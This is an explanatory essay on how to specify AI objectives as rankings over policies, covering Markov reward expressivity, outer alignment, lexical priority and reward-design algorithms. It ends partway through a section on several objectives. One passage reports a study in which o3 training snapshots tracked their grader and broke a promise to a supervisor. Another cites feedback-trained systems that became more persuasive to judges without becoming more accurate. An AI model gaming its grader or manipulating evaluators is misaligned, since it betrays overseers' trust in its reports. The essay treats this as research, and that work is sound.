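# Specifying an Objective That Captures What Humans Want: Rankings over Policies and Their Limits

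## Background: policies, rewards and the aim of an exact objective

One way to build an AI system that does what people want is to give it an objective, a rule that scores behaviour, chosen so that the behaviour people want scores highest. The system then searches for high-scoring behaviour, through training or planning, until the score stops rising. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this approach in 1960, writing that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interfere with should first make certain that it is "the purpose which we really desire". Van Roy (2025), in a set of lecture notes titled *Reward Learning*, quotes the warning next to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold.

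For some tasks, the objective is easy to write. Van Roy points out that in chess, a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position captures everything the player cares about. Writing an objective is harder for most tasks outside games. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues observe that tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in score, and that the user has only an implicit understanding of what doing them well means.

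### A robot with two places

Much of the theory of objectives uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a running score. A toy example adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) introduces it. A robot works in two places, A and B. At each place it takes action 1 (say, sweeping) or action 2 (mopping), and either way it then moves to the other place.

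The robot's *state* is its location. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. In the toy example every move has a certain outcome, but a real robot's wheels might slip one time in ten. In the standard model, these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's mop dried out after three uses, "at A" would no longer be a full state, and the state would have to be "at A, with two uses left".

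A *policy* specifies, for every state, which action to take or the probability of taking each action. The robot has four deterministic policies, each with a two-digit name in which the first digit gives the action at A and the second gives the action at B. Under policy 12, the robot sweeps A and mops B. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy. Starting at A, policy 12 produces the trajectory A, sweep, B, mop, A, sweep and so on.

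The *reward*, a number attached to each step, defines the robot's goal. Suppose sweeping A earns 1, mopping A earns 2, sweeping B earns 0 and mopping B earns 1. This is a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount between 0 and 1. If the robot sweeps A, sweeps B and then mops A, it earns 1, 0 and 2. At a discount of 0.9 the return is

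1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 2) = 1 + 0 + 1.62 = 2.62.

None of the four deterministic policies could produce this run, since each always does the same thing at A, but a policy that tosses a coin at A could. If the policy or the environment is random, the return can vary from run to run, and the *value* of a policy is its average return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a robot never stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

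A robot that starts at A returns there every second step, so its rewards at A have weights 1, 0.81, 0.81² and so on, which add up to 1/0.19. Its rewards at B each come one step later, so their weights add up to 0.9/0.19. The value of each of the four deterministic policies is therefore (reward at A + 0.9 × reward at B) / 0.19.

| Policy | Reward at A | Reward at B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 5.26 |
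| 12 | 1 | 1 | 10.00 |
| 21 | 2 | 0 | 10.53 |
| 22 | 2 | 1 | 15.26 |

So this reward function ranks the policies in the order 22, 21, 12, 11. The order is what matters, and a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, raises every value by 50 but doesn't change the ranking. Abel and Ho (2026) make this point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* with a distinction borrowed from linguistics. They treat reward as syntax, a notation whose meaning is a preference over policies.

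People use rewards instead of stating the ranking directly mainly because rewards are much shorter to write down. With a hundred places and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, more than 10³⁰, and nobody can list them in order. A reward for each action in each place takes two hundred numbers. But two hundred numbers cannot reproduce every possible ordering of so many policies, and even the two-place robot has goals that no Markov reward expresses.

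### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. A scalar is a single number, so the hypothesis implies that one number per step can represent whatever trade-off people want among speed, safety and courtesy, without a separate score for each.

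Sutton and Barto's textbook supports the reward hypothesis with examples: a walking robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, a maze runner that loses 1 for every step before it escapes, and a robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects. They also say the formulation has proved flexible in practice. That is a fair reason to use reward, but a list of goals that fit is weak evidence that all goals do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the hypothesis to Sutton in 2004. Instead of giving a yes or no answer, it works out the conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

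Even where the hypothesis holds, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists. The designer still has to find it, and the textbook gives examples of getting it wrong. A designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces may get a program that captures pieces and loses the game. In an exercise from the same chapter, a maze robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and readers must explain why it shows no improvement. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the objective ranks fast and slow escapes equally even though the designer wanted a fast one.

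Leike and colleagues proposed learning such rules instead of writing them by hand. In their scheme, reward modeling, a user gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a *reward model* learns to predict that feedback, and a second system trains with those predictions as its reward. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The scheme assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues expect a correct reward function to eliminate a whole class of safety problems, including harmful side effects and cheating when nobody is watching.

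Leike and colleagues support this aim with a short existence argument. Let H be the set of all histories in which the system behaves as intended. If H is not empty, then some reward function makes every optimal policy produce behaviour from H. One such function rewards the system every few steps if, and only if, its history so far belongs to H. (If chance plays a part, the argument also needs some policy that is certain to stay inside H.) This reward depends on the whole history, so it is not in general a Markov reward. It also separates intended from unintended behaviour without ranking the behaviour within either group. Anyone who could write down H would already have solved the problem. Leike and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They ask whether a reward model could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases, and they describe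 their proposal as a research direction with no guarantee of success. They also set aside the question of whose intentions the system should follow.

### Getting the best policy right, or the whole ranking

The correct objective would be *outer aligned*, a term Evan Hubinger (2020) defines in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", have aligned goals. A model's goal, as shown by its behaviour, is aligned if pursuing it flawlessly would involve no action that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Perfect training means that the model responds optimally to every input it actually encounters, in training and in use. In the comments on the post, Hubinger grants that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down where the reward isn't clearly defined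 over the whole world the system acts in.

The word "all" matters because a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including terrible ones, and so fails the test. But the definition doesn't constrain how a reward function ranks the policies that aren't optimal. In the robot example, suppose people want policy 22, could live with 21 and would hate 12. The rewards in the table rank the policies in that order. If the reward for mopping B rises from 1 to 2, policy 22 still comes first, at 20.00, but 12 rises to 14.74, above 21, which stays at 10.53. Both reward functions are outer aligned, but only the original ranks the policies as people do. If training stops short of the optimum, the modified one favours the policy people hate over the one they could live with.

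Abel and colleagues make a similar complaint about tasks that name only a goal. In a grid with an exit and a fire, "reach the exit as fast as possible" does not distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that idles at the start, though anyone would prefer the second. An exact ranking of policies does distinguish them, and it also implies outer alignment, provided the best available policy is acceptable. An exact ranking is therefore a stronger requirement than outer alignment. Real training seems to need at least some of that extra strength, because real systems rarely reach the optimum and the objective has to compare the imperfect policies they pass through.

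Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, seemed to mean something like the stronger demand when he described the outer objective in an interview as "a ranking over systems" that captures how good it would be for humans to deploy a system with a given behaviour. The plan is to specify this objective and then build a system that adopts it as its own. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) includes the interview and argues against the plan. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2023) summarises Turner's objection as the claim that capturing "what we want" to a very high degree, training on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else each involve a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If Turner is right, an exact objective could be both unattainable and unnecessary.

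Part of Turner's case rests on the difference between the objective people specify and the goal a trained system ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification when the given objective is a poor proxy for the intended one, and goal misgeneralisation when the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one example of misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Turner argues more generally that reward shapes a system by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that the system need not pursue reward itself. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish away may come to pursue tidy rooms and be indifferent to reward. In 2025 he conceded that he had not accounted for language models, whose earlier training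 on text makes thoughts about reward available from the start. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, have since found models that do track their grader, the process that scores their outputs. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, gave copies of each snapshot opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and set a task that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. Whether a system pursues its reward therefore seems to depend on the system and on how long it has trained. The questions from here on concern the objective that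 people specify, not the goal a system comes to pursue.

Suppose there is a ranking of policies that people really want followed, and call it the *true objective*. One gap is between this ranking and reward, since there may be no reward function that gives the policies values in the right order. A second is between the true objective and the *proxy objective* that designers write down or learn in its place. A proxy that is nearly right can still give its top score to a policy people would hate, which is the root of reward hacking. A third is between human evaluations and human values, since designers learn about the true objective largely from people's judgements, which can be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them without getting more of the answers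 right.

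## What a ranking over policies is and what it can say

A ranking over policies, or *policy ordering*, compares every policy in an environment with every other. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines it as a relation, "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive, which mathematicians call a total preorder. Complete means that for any two policies, one is at least as good as the other, and if this holds in both directions, they tie. Transitive means that if policy 22 is at least as good as 21, and 21 is at least as good as 12, then 22 is at least as good as 12. The cleaning robot's four deterministic policies allow 75 different orderings, counting those with ties.

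Completeness is a strong requirement because it allows ties but not the absence of an opinion. Bowling and colleagues illustrate a tie with someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana, and contrast this with virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers think nobody can compare at all. Abel and colleagues require less by using partial orderings, in which a designer may leave some pairs of policies uncompared.

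Stating a wish as a ranking over whole policies seems to fit how people already judge behaviour. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by James MacGlashan and colleagues that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its entire policy, not only on its current state.

### Weaker ways to state a wish

The simplest alternative is a *set of acceptable policies*, which only sorts policies into good and bad. The robot's four policies allow only 15 such sets. None of them can express the earlier example, in which people want policy 22, could live with 21 and would hate 12, because that takes three levels.

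A designer could instead assign a score to each end state, such as "the parcel is at the door by noon". This works for a courier as long as nobody cares how the parcel got there. If one courier drives carefully and another runs a red light, but both arrive at the same minute, they get the same score because the end state is the same.

A *ranking of trajectories* fixes this, since the red light is part of the run. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should reach its goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point in under twenty. But a policy usually produces different runs on different occasions, and a ranking of single runs doesn't determine how to compare mixtures of runs. For example, ranking three runs as best, middling and worst leaves open whether getting the middling run for certain is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst.

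One way to rank policies is to give every trajectory a number and compare each policy's average. Some ordinary human demands can't be expressed this way. Suppose a lender's system decides one loan application per run. The applicant is equally likely to come from group X or group Y, and all applicants are equally creditworthy. People want the system to approve both groups at the same rate, whatever that rate is. No single run can violate this demand, because each run contains only one applicant and one decision.

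There are four possible runs. Let their scores be a for X approved, b for X denied, c for Y approved and d for Y denied. The averages are then:

| Policy | Equal rates? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | Yes | (a + c)/2 |
| Deny everyone | Yes | (b + d)/2 |
| Approve only X | No | (a + d)/2 |
| Approve only Y | No | (b + c)/2 |

The two fair policies add up to (a + b + c + d)/2, and so do the two unfair ones. Whatever the four scores are, the fair policies cannot both beat both unfair ones. (If one run covered ten thousand applications, the approval rates would nearly show up within it, and a score for the run could penalise the gap.)

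A *ranking of lotteries over trajectories* can express the preference in the lender example. A policy's trajectory lottery lists the probability that the policy produces each possible trajectory. This includes the approval rates, so people can rank lotteries with a smaller gap between those rates higher.

A ranking of lotteries doesn't account for what a policy would do in situations that never arise. For example, two purchasing systems might differ only in whether they would accept a bribe. If nobody ever offers one, both systems produce the same lottery, so a ranking of lotteries must rank them equally. A ranking of policies can rank them differently, because a policy specifies an action for every state, including those never visited.

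### Seventeen ways to write an objective

Researchers have proposed many notations for objectives, and Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them by the policy orderings they can express. One notation is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every ordering that the other can. For each of the 289 ordered pairs (17 × 17), they either proved that this relation holds or gave a counterexample.

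Several of the 17 are equivalent, which leaves 11 distinct levels of expressive power. The table follows one path from the least expressive level to the most expressive.

| Notation | What the designer supplies | A wish it can express and the row above cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each kind of step | (bottom row) |
| Reward machine | Markov rewards that switch according to a finite memory of the run | Take a different action in each of two places |
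| Scores for trajectories | A number for each whole run, then averaged | Never press the button; any chance of pressing it is equally bad |
| Scores for trajectory lotteries | A number for each lottery | Succeed at least half the time; beyond that, no preference |
| Rankings of trajectory lotteries | An ordering of lotteries | Safety strictly first, then speed |
| Scores for policies | A number for each policy | Refuse a bribe that nobody ever offers |
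| Policy orderings | The ordering itself | Safety strictly first, then speed |

Each notation can express everything in the rows above it, except that scores for policies cannot express every ranking of lotteries. This is why "Safety strictly first" appears twice.

Markov rewards and reward machines can't express the ranking in the button example because they make a policy's value continuous, so a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in its value. In an endless run, a robot that presses the button with a probability of one in a million at every step will almost certainly press it eventually. People who want it never pressed would rank that robot equal to one that presses it constantly and below one that never does. Their ranking therefore drops suddenly when the probability of pressing rises above zero, and a continuous value can't reproduce that drop.

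No pair of scores for individual runs can express the preference in the half-the-time example. Suppose a system chooses between run A and run B, and people are content if it picks A with probability at least one half. Always choosing A must rank above always choosing B, so A needs a higher score than B. But always choosing A must also tie with tossing a coin, so A's score must equal the average of the two scores, which is possible only if the scores are equal.

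Other notations don't fit into a single order of expressiveness. *Linear temporal logic* describes a goal as a formula that is true or false of a whole run, such as "eventually visit the charger". Because each run gets only a 1 or a 0, the logic cannot strictly order three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. *Limit-average reward* uses the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, so it ignores anything that happens only in an opening stretch, however long. Subramani and colleagues found five notations, including these two and reward machines, that can each express some ordering the other four cannot, so switching from one to another always loses some orderings.

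Much of the comparison relies on *visit counts*, which researchers also call the occupancy measure. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state and moves to each next state. With a discount of 0.9 and a start at A, policy 12 has a visit count of 5.26 for sweeping A and 4.74 for mopping B. Multiplying each count by its reward, which is 1 in both cases, and adding the results gives the value of 10.00 found earlier. Subramani and colleagues prove that two policies have the same visit counts exactly when they have the same trajectory lottery, so a ranking over one is also a ranking over the other.

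That result holds for policies that depend only on the current state. A robot with memory could toss a coin once, at the start, and then repeat the same action forever. Its visit counts would match those of a robot that tosses a new coin at every step, but the two would behave differently within a run, which would matter to someone who values consistency. The hierarchy therefore changes for policies with memory. Subramani and colleagues note that rankings of visit counts, which are close to the top in their main comparison, can no longer express everything a reward machine can.

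Policy orderings trivially rank first in expressiveness, because every other notation is a way of producing a policy ordering. This ranking is not evidence that anyone could use a policy ordering in practice.

### Orderings that no number can represent

Any complete ordering of a finite list of policies can be expressed as scores. With four policies, for example, the best gets 4, the next gets 3, and so on. Once policies can randomise, there are infinitely many of them, and some orderings cannot be expressed as scores.

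The standard example of a ranking that no scoring rule can reproduce is lexical priority, in which a second concern matters only when policies tie on the first. Suppose a robot locks the door with probability p and then waters the plants with probability q. People rank policies by p, and compare q only when the values of p are equal. If some scoring rule reproduced this ranking, then for any fixed p, a policy that always waters would score higher than one that never does, so each p would have an interval of scores between those two. The interval for a higher p would lie entirely above the interval for a lower p, so no two would overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each p would have a different fraction. But there are uncountably many probabilities between 0 and 1 and only countably many fractions, so the scoring rule cannot exist. The economist Gérard Debreu used the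 lexical ordering to make this point in 1954, and Subramani and colleagues build a small environment where the same argument applies to policies.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) connects lexical priority to safety by considering an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. In one illustration, a system has four steps left and some moves carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, it should give up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it should go for the reward. The system has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. The paper builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that a list of numbers compared in order of priority can represent any preferences that satisfy the usual rationality axioms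 except continuity.

People who call for safety first may not want lexical priority. Under lexical priority, the second concern would almost never count, because two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk. A delivery robot that followed such a ranking would accept an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident. Most people who ask for safety first probably want a very heavy weight on safety, and an ordinary score can express that. In the door example, the score 1000p + q agrees with the lexical ranking whenever two policies differ in p by more than one in a thousand.

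### Expressive power and ease of use

Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 notations is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the part about expressiveness, but the part about optimisation is closer to an informed guess, because they did not study how hard each notation is to optimise, a limitation they acknowledge.

Their constructions give some reason for the suspicion. One notation near the top combines the values of several reward functions. To reach its full power, it may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 10 × 4 × 10, or 400 reward functions. One proof chooses rewards so that no two infinite runs have the same return, then decodes the run from its return. This works in theory, but computers store numbers with limited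 precision, so two different runs could end up with the same stored return.

Markov reward, by contrast, is easier to use in planning and learning but can express less. Abel and Ho attribute much of its popularity to *dynamic programming*, a method that works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. This method, which many planning and learning algorithms rely on, suits Markov reward because the reward for a step doesn't depend on the past. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate find that Markov reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve attitudes to risk, or most "modal" tasks. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists the right way to express goals to AI systems as an open question, with discounted Markov reward as the default answer but not a self-evidently correct one.

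### Is a policy ordering any use as an ideal?

An obvious objection to ranking policies is that there are too many of them. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, which make about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs. A person who judged one pair per second would need more than 17,000 years to judge them all. Transitivity would let them skip most pairs and sort the list in about 20 million comparisons, but that would still take nearly eight months of nonstop work. Even a toy environment with 20 states and 4 actions has more than a trillion policies.

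Nobody can write out the whole ranking, but that is a problem only for methods that require it. People can have a definite preference between any two policies they are shown without having compared every pair, just as an English speaker can judge sentences nobody has written down. Some methods also need only a small part of the ranking. When Abel and colleagues compute a reward function for a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single action. In the 10-state environment, each policy has 30 such neighbours.

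A deeper objection is that ranking policies as people would may be an empty ideal. It comes close to restating the problem, because it assumes that the intended behaviour is already known. Requiring a system to optimise some objective does not help either, because every policy is optimal for the objective that gives it a score of 1 and every other policy a score of 0. A robot that drives into walls all day would therefore meet the requirement.

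The ideal has content once we treat people's preferences as a fact about the world. In the earlier example, raising the reward for mopping B from 1 to 2 moved policy 12 above 21. That change was a mistake because people prefer 21, and comparing those two policies is enough to show this. A policy ordering determines what counts as an error in an objective, though it doesn't provide a method for finding a good one.

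A third difficulty is that a ranking over policies applies to only one environment. Suppose an engineer rewires the cleaning robot so that action 1 mops and action 2 sweeps. People who want both places mopped used to rank policy 22 first and now rank 11 first, so their ranking has reversed even though they still want the same thing. If the robot moves to a building with new rooms, its old policies don't cover the new states, so the old ranking doesn't apply at all.

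Rewards can have this problem too. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them, even when the environments have the same states and actions. A designer who is unsure which environment the system will operate in may therefore be unable to choose a reward, although each possible environment has a suitable one. For a known, finite list of environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a shared reward if one exists.

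### Behaviour or outcomes

Bowling and colleagues avoid the dependence on the environment by defining a goal as a preference over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that a system might experience, and over lotteries of such histories. The environment is not part of the goal and only determines which histories can occur and how likely they are. Preferences over policies are derived from preferences over histories. People prefer one policy to another if, from some length of history onwards, they always prefer the histories it tends to produce. The goal "both places mopped" then stays the same after the rewiring, provided the observations show what the robot did to the floor.

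Bowling and colleagues also object on philosophical grounds to starting from behaviour. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a goal is just a ranking of policies, they argue, then the goal already specifies the best policy, and computation only has to carry out that policy or rewrite it in another form. They think intelligence surely involves more than that.

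Abel and Ho, who treat reward as notation for a preference over policies, suspect instead that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to a preference relation of some kind. But they don't think behaviour can replace the notation, because goals can be combined in a way that the behaviours they produce cannot. They imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another situation the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals first and then planning gives a route that collects all three.

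The rat example largely answers the objection about intelligence. The rules of chess and the aim of winning determine which strategies are better, but nobody can read the best strategy off the rules. Similarly, a short description can determine a ranking of policies and still leave almost all of the search for the best one to be done. The objection of Bowling and colleagues applies to a designer who hands over the ranking itself, which is impossible anyway given the numbers above, but it is much weaker when the designer gives a shorter description that defines the ranking.

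The two accounts still differ on the bribe that nobody offers. For Bowling and colleagues, two policies that produce identical histories must tie, so a preference between them violates one of the account's assumptions. That seems right if the environment is exactly as described, because the difference could never matter to anyone. But designers are rarely certain that a state is unreachable, and a person who prefers the system that would refuse the bribe may doubt the description. An outcome-based account can accommodate this doubt by giving the bribe a small probability, so that the two systems no longer produce the same histories. A policy ordering captures the preference directly, but only because it covers behavior in every state, including states people have never thought about.

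## Goals that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment to study which goals a reward can express. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learning system that will do whatever earns him the most reward. Alice may know every detail of Bob's environment, but she can convey the task only by choosing a Markov reward. The researchers find that a Markov reward that conveys her task doesn't always exist, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories.

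A reward can realise a set of acceptable policies in two ways. In the *equal* version, all acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower value. In the *range* version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

Suppose Alice objects only to the cleaning robot's policy 22, which mops both places. A reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping gives policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 the values 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0. This realises her task in the range version, because the three policies she accepts all have higher values than 22. No reward realises it in the equal version, which also requires those three policies to tie. Policies 11 and 12 tie only if sweeping and mopping earn the same reward at B, and 11 and 21 tie only if they earn the same reward at A. If both hold, 22 has the same value as the other three.

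### A different action in each place

Now suppose Alice wants the robot to sweep one place and mop the other, and doesn't mind which is which. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21. The robot goes back and forth between A and B whatever it does, so its action in one place has no effect on what it can earn in the other. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total discounted reward it collects at A under actions 1 and 2, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same totals for B. Then

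V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁) = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If 12 and 21 both beat 11 and 22, the left side would have to be larger than the right, so no Markov reward realises either version of the task. With the rewards from the earlier table, both pairs add up to about 20.5. The same arithmetic ruled out scoring the lender's runs one at a time.

The proof uses the robot's fixed path, but Abel and colleagues point out that no Markov reward can express the task under any discount or any transitions between the two places. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result, gives one way to see this. If a policy is not optimal from any one of the states, then changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. Changing one action in 12 or 21 always gives 11 or 22, which the task requires to be strictly worse. So 12 and 21 must both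 be optimal from every state. But then either action is optimal in either place, which makes 11 and 22 optimal too.

Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for each of the three kinds of task, there are pairs of an environment and a task for which no Markov reward realises the task. Abel and Ho later restated the result informally as saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward realises. Taken literally, this is false for an environment with only one state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others realises any set. The stronger statement is true when there are at least two states and two actions, because the argument from single changes works for any two policies that differ in exactly two states.

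A more everyday example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whether left, right, up or down. Any Markov reward that makes all four of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to go left in one cell and up in the next. In another example from Abel and colleagues, a robot should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't take that into account.

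Skalse and Abate give a general test for the equal version. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that choose only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. "A different action in each place" fails because the lists would have to include both actions in both places, which would also allow 11 and 22. The test also rules out goals that require randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would also be optimal.

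A Markov reward can, however, make any single deterministic policy optimal by assigning 0 to the actions the policy prescribes and −1 to all others. These results therefore don't limit a designer who already knows the best policy and doesn't care how the others rank. They matter when several different policies are acceptable, or when training may stop at a policy that isn't the best.

Abel and colleagues also give a less interesting counterexample, in which Alice accepts one policy but rejects another that differs only in a state the robot never reaches, so no reward can separate them.

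### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Alice can check whether her task is expressible by using an algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. The algorithm first computes each policy's visit counts, which leaves the rewards as the only unknowns in that policy's value. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the rewards. Finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a *linear program*, which computers solve efficiently.

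For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, meaning all the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one action.
2. Compute the visit counts of the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value (the range version drops this).
4. Require each acceptable policy to beat each fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
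5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the best ε is above zero, return those rewards. If not, report that no reward exists.

Suppose Alice accepts only policy 22, so the fringe consists of 12 and 21. Rewards need some limit, because otherwise doubling them would double the margin. If they must lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is 1 for mopping and 0 for sweeping. Policy 22 is then worth 10, 21 is worth 5.26 and 12 is worth 4.74, so the margin is 10 − 5.26 = 4.74.

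Policy 11 has the lowest value, 0, even though it appears in none of the constraints. The constraints still guarantee that it is worse than every acceptable policy. A chain of single-action improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, which must be acceptable, and this chain has to pass through the fringe. Every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one, so any policy below the fringe in the chain is worse too.

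For the task of using a different action in each place, the fringe is 11 and 22. Let v be the shared value of 12 and 21. The constraints require V₁₁ + ε ≤ v and V₂₂ + ε ≤ v, and adding them gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2v. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ equals 2v, so ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports failure.

Similar programs handle orderings of policies and trajectories. They are efficient relative to the length of the ordering Alice supplies, but that helps little if she has to list a million policies. The method also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem for policy orderings becomes NP-hard if rewards can take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case.

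### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To estimate how often a reward exists, Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on random tasks in small environments, most with four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies.

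In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The range version was often achievable when the equal version wasn't. Most clearly, the share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more spread out. The argument from single changes may explain this, because if an acceptable policy has no acceptable neighbour one action away, a reward can't put it in the set alongside a better policy.

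These results show that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but they don't measure how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, because nobody chooses goals by drawing policies at random. A person is far more likely to want everything mopped than to want an arbitrary pair of policies with nothing in common. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

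In a second experiment, they used the algorithm to design a reward for the grid with an exit and a fire, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepts two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a neighbouring cell and instead rely on slips to get past it. They trained Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, 50 times on the designed reward and 50 times on the usual one (+1 for the exit, −1 for the fire). It quickly learned one of the acceptable policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual one. This confirms that the designed reward works as intended, but the comparison inherently favours it because success was measured by similarity to the two policies Alice had started from.

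Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may need different rewards in different environments. Their example has two places, and Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so she is asking him to end up in the first place and stay there. In the other environment the meanings are reversed, so he should end up in the second place. A reward that depends only on the state can favour one place or the other, but not both. The proof needs that restriction, because a reward for taking the listed action in each place would work in both environments. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action, but they don't prove it.

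### Several aims, risk and possibility

Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express some tasks, but they don't characterise those tasks in general. Skalse and Abate determine, for three familiar kinds of goal, when a Markov reward can reproduce the goal's ordering of all policies, including those that randomise.

With *several objectives*, each policy has a value for each objective, and some rule combines these values into a ranking. The MaxMin rule, for example, judges a policy by its worst value. Suppose a system answers a stream of requests, and each answer is either quick, which earns 1 for speed, or careful, which earns 1 for accuracy. At a discount of 0.9, always being quick is worth 10 for speed and 0 for accuracy, and always being careful is worth 0 and 10. Tossing a coin each time is worth 5 and 5. MaxMin therefore scores the three policies 0, 0 and 5. No single reward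 of x for a quick answer and y for a careful one can produce this ranking. The first two policies would be worth 10x and 10y, and since they must tie, x would have to equal y. Tossing a coin would then also be worth 10x, but MaxMin ranks it above the other two.

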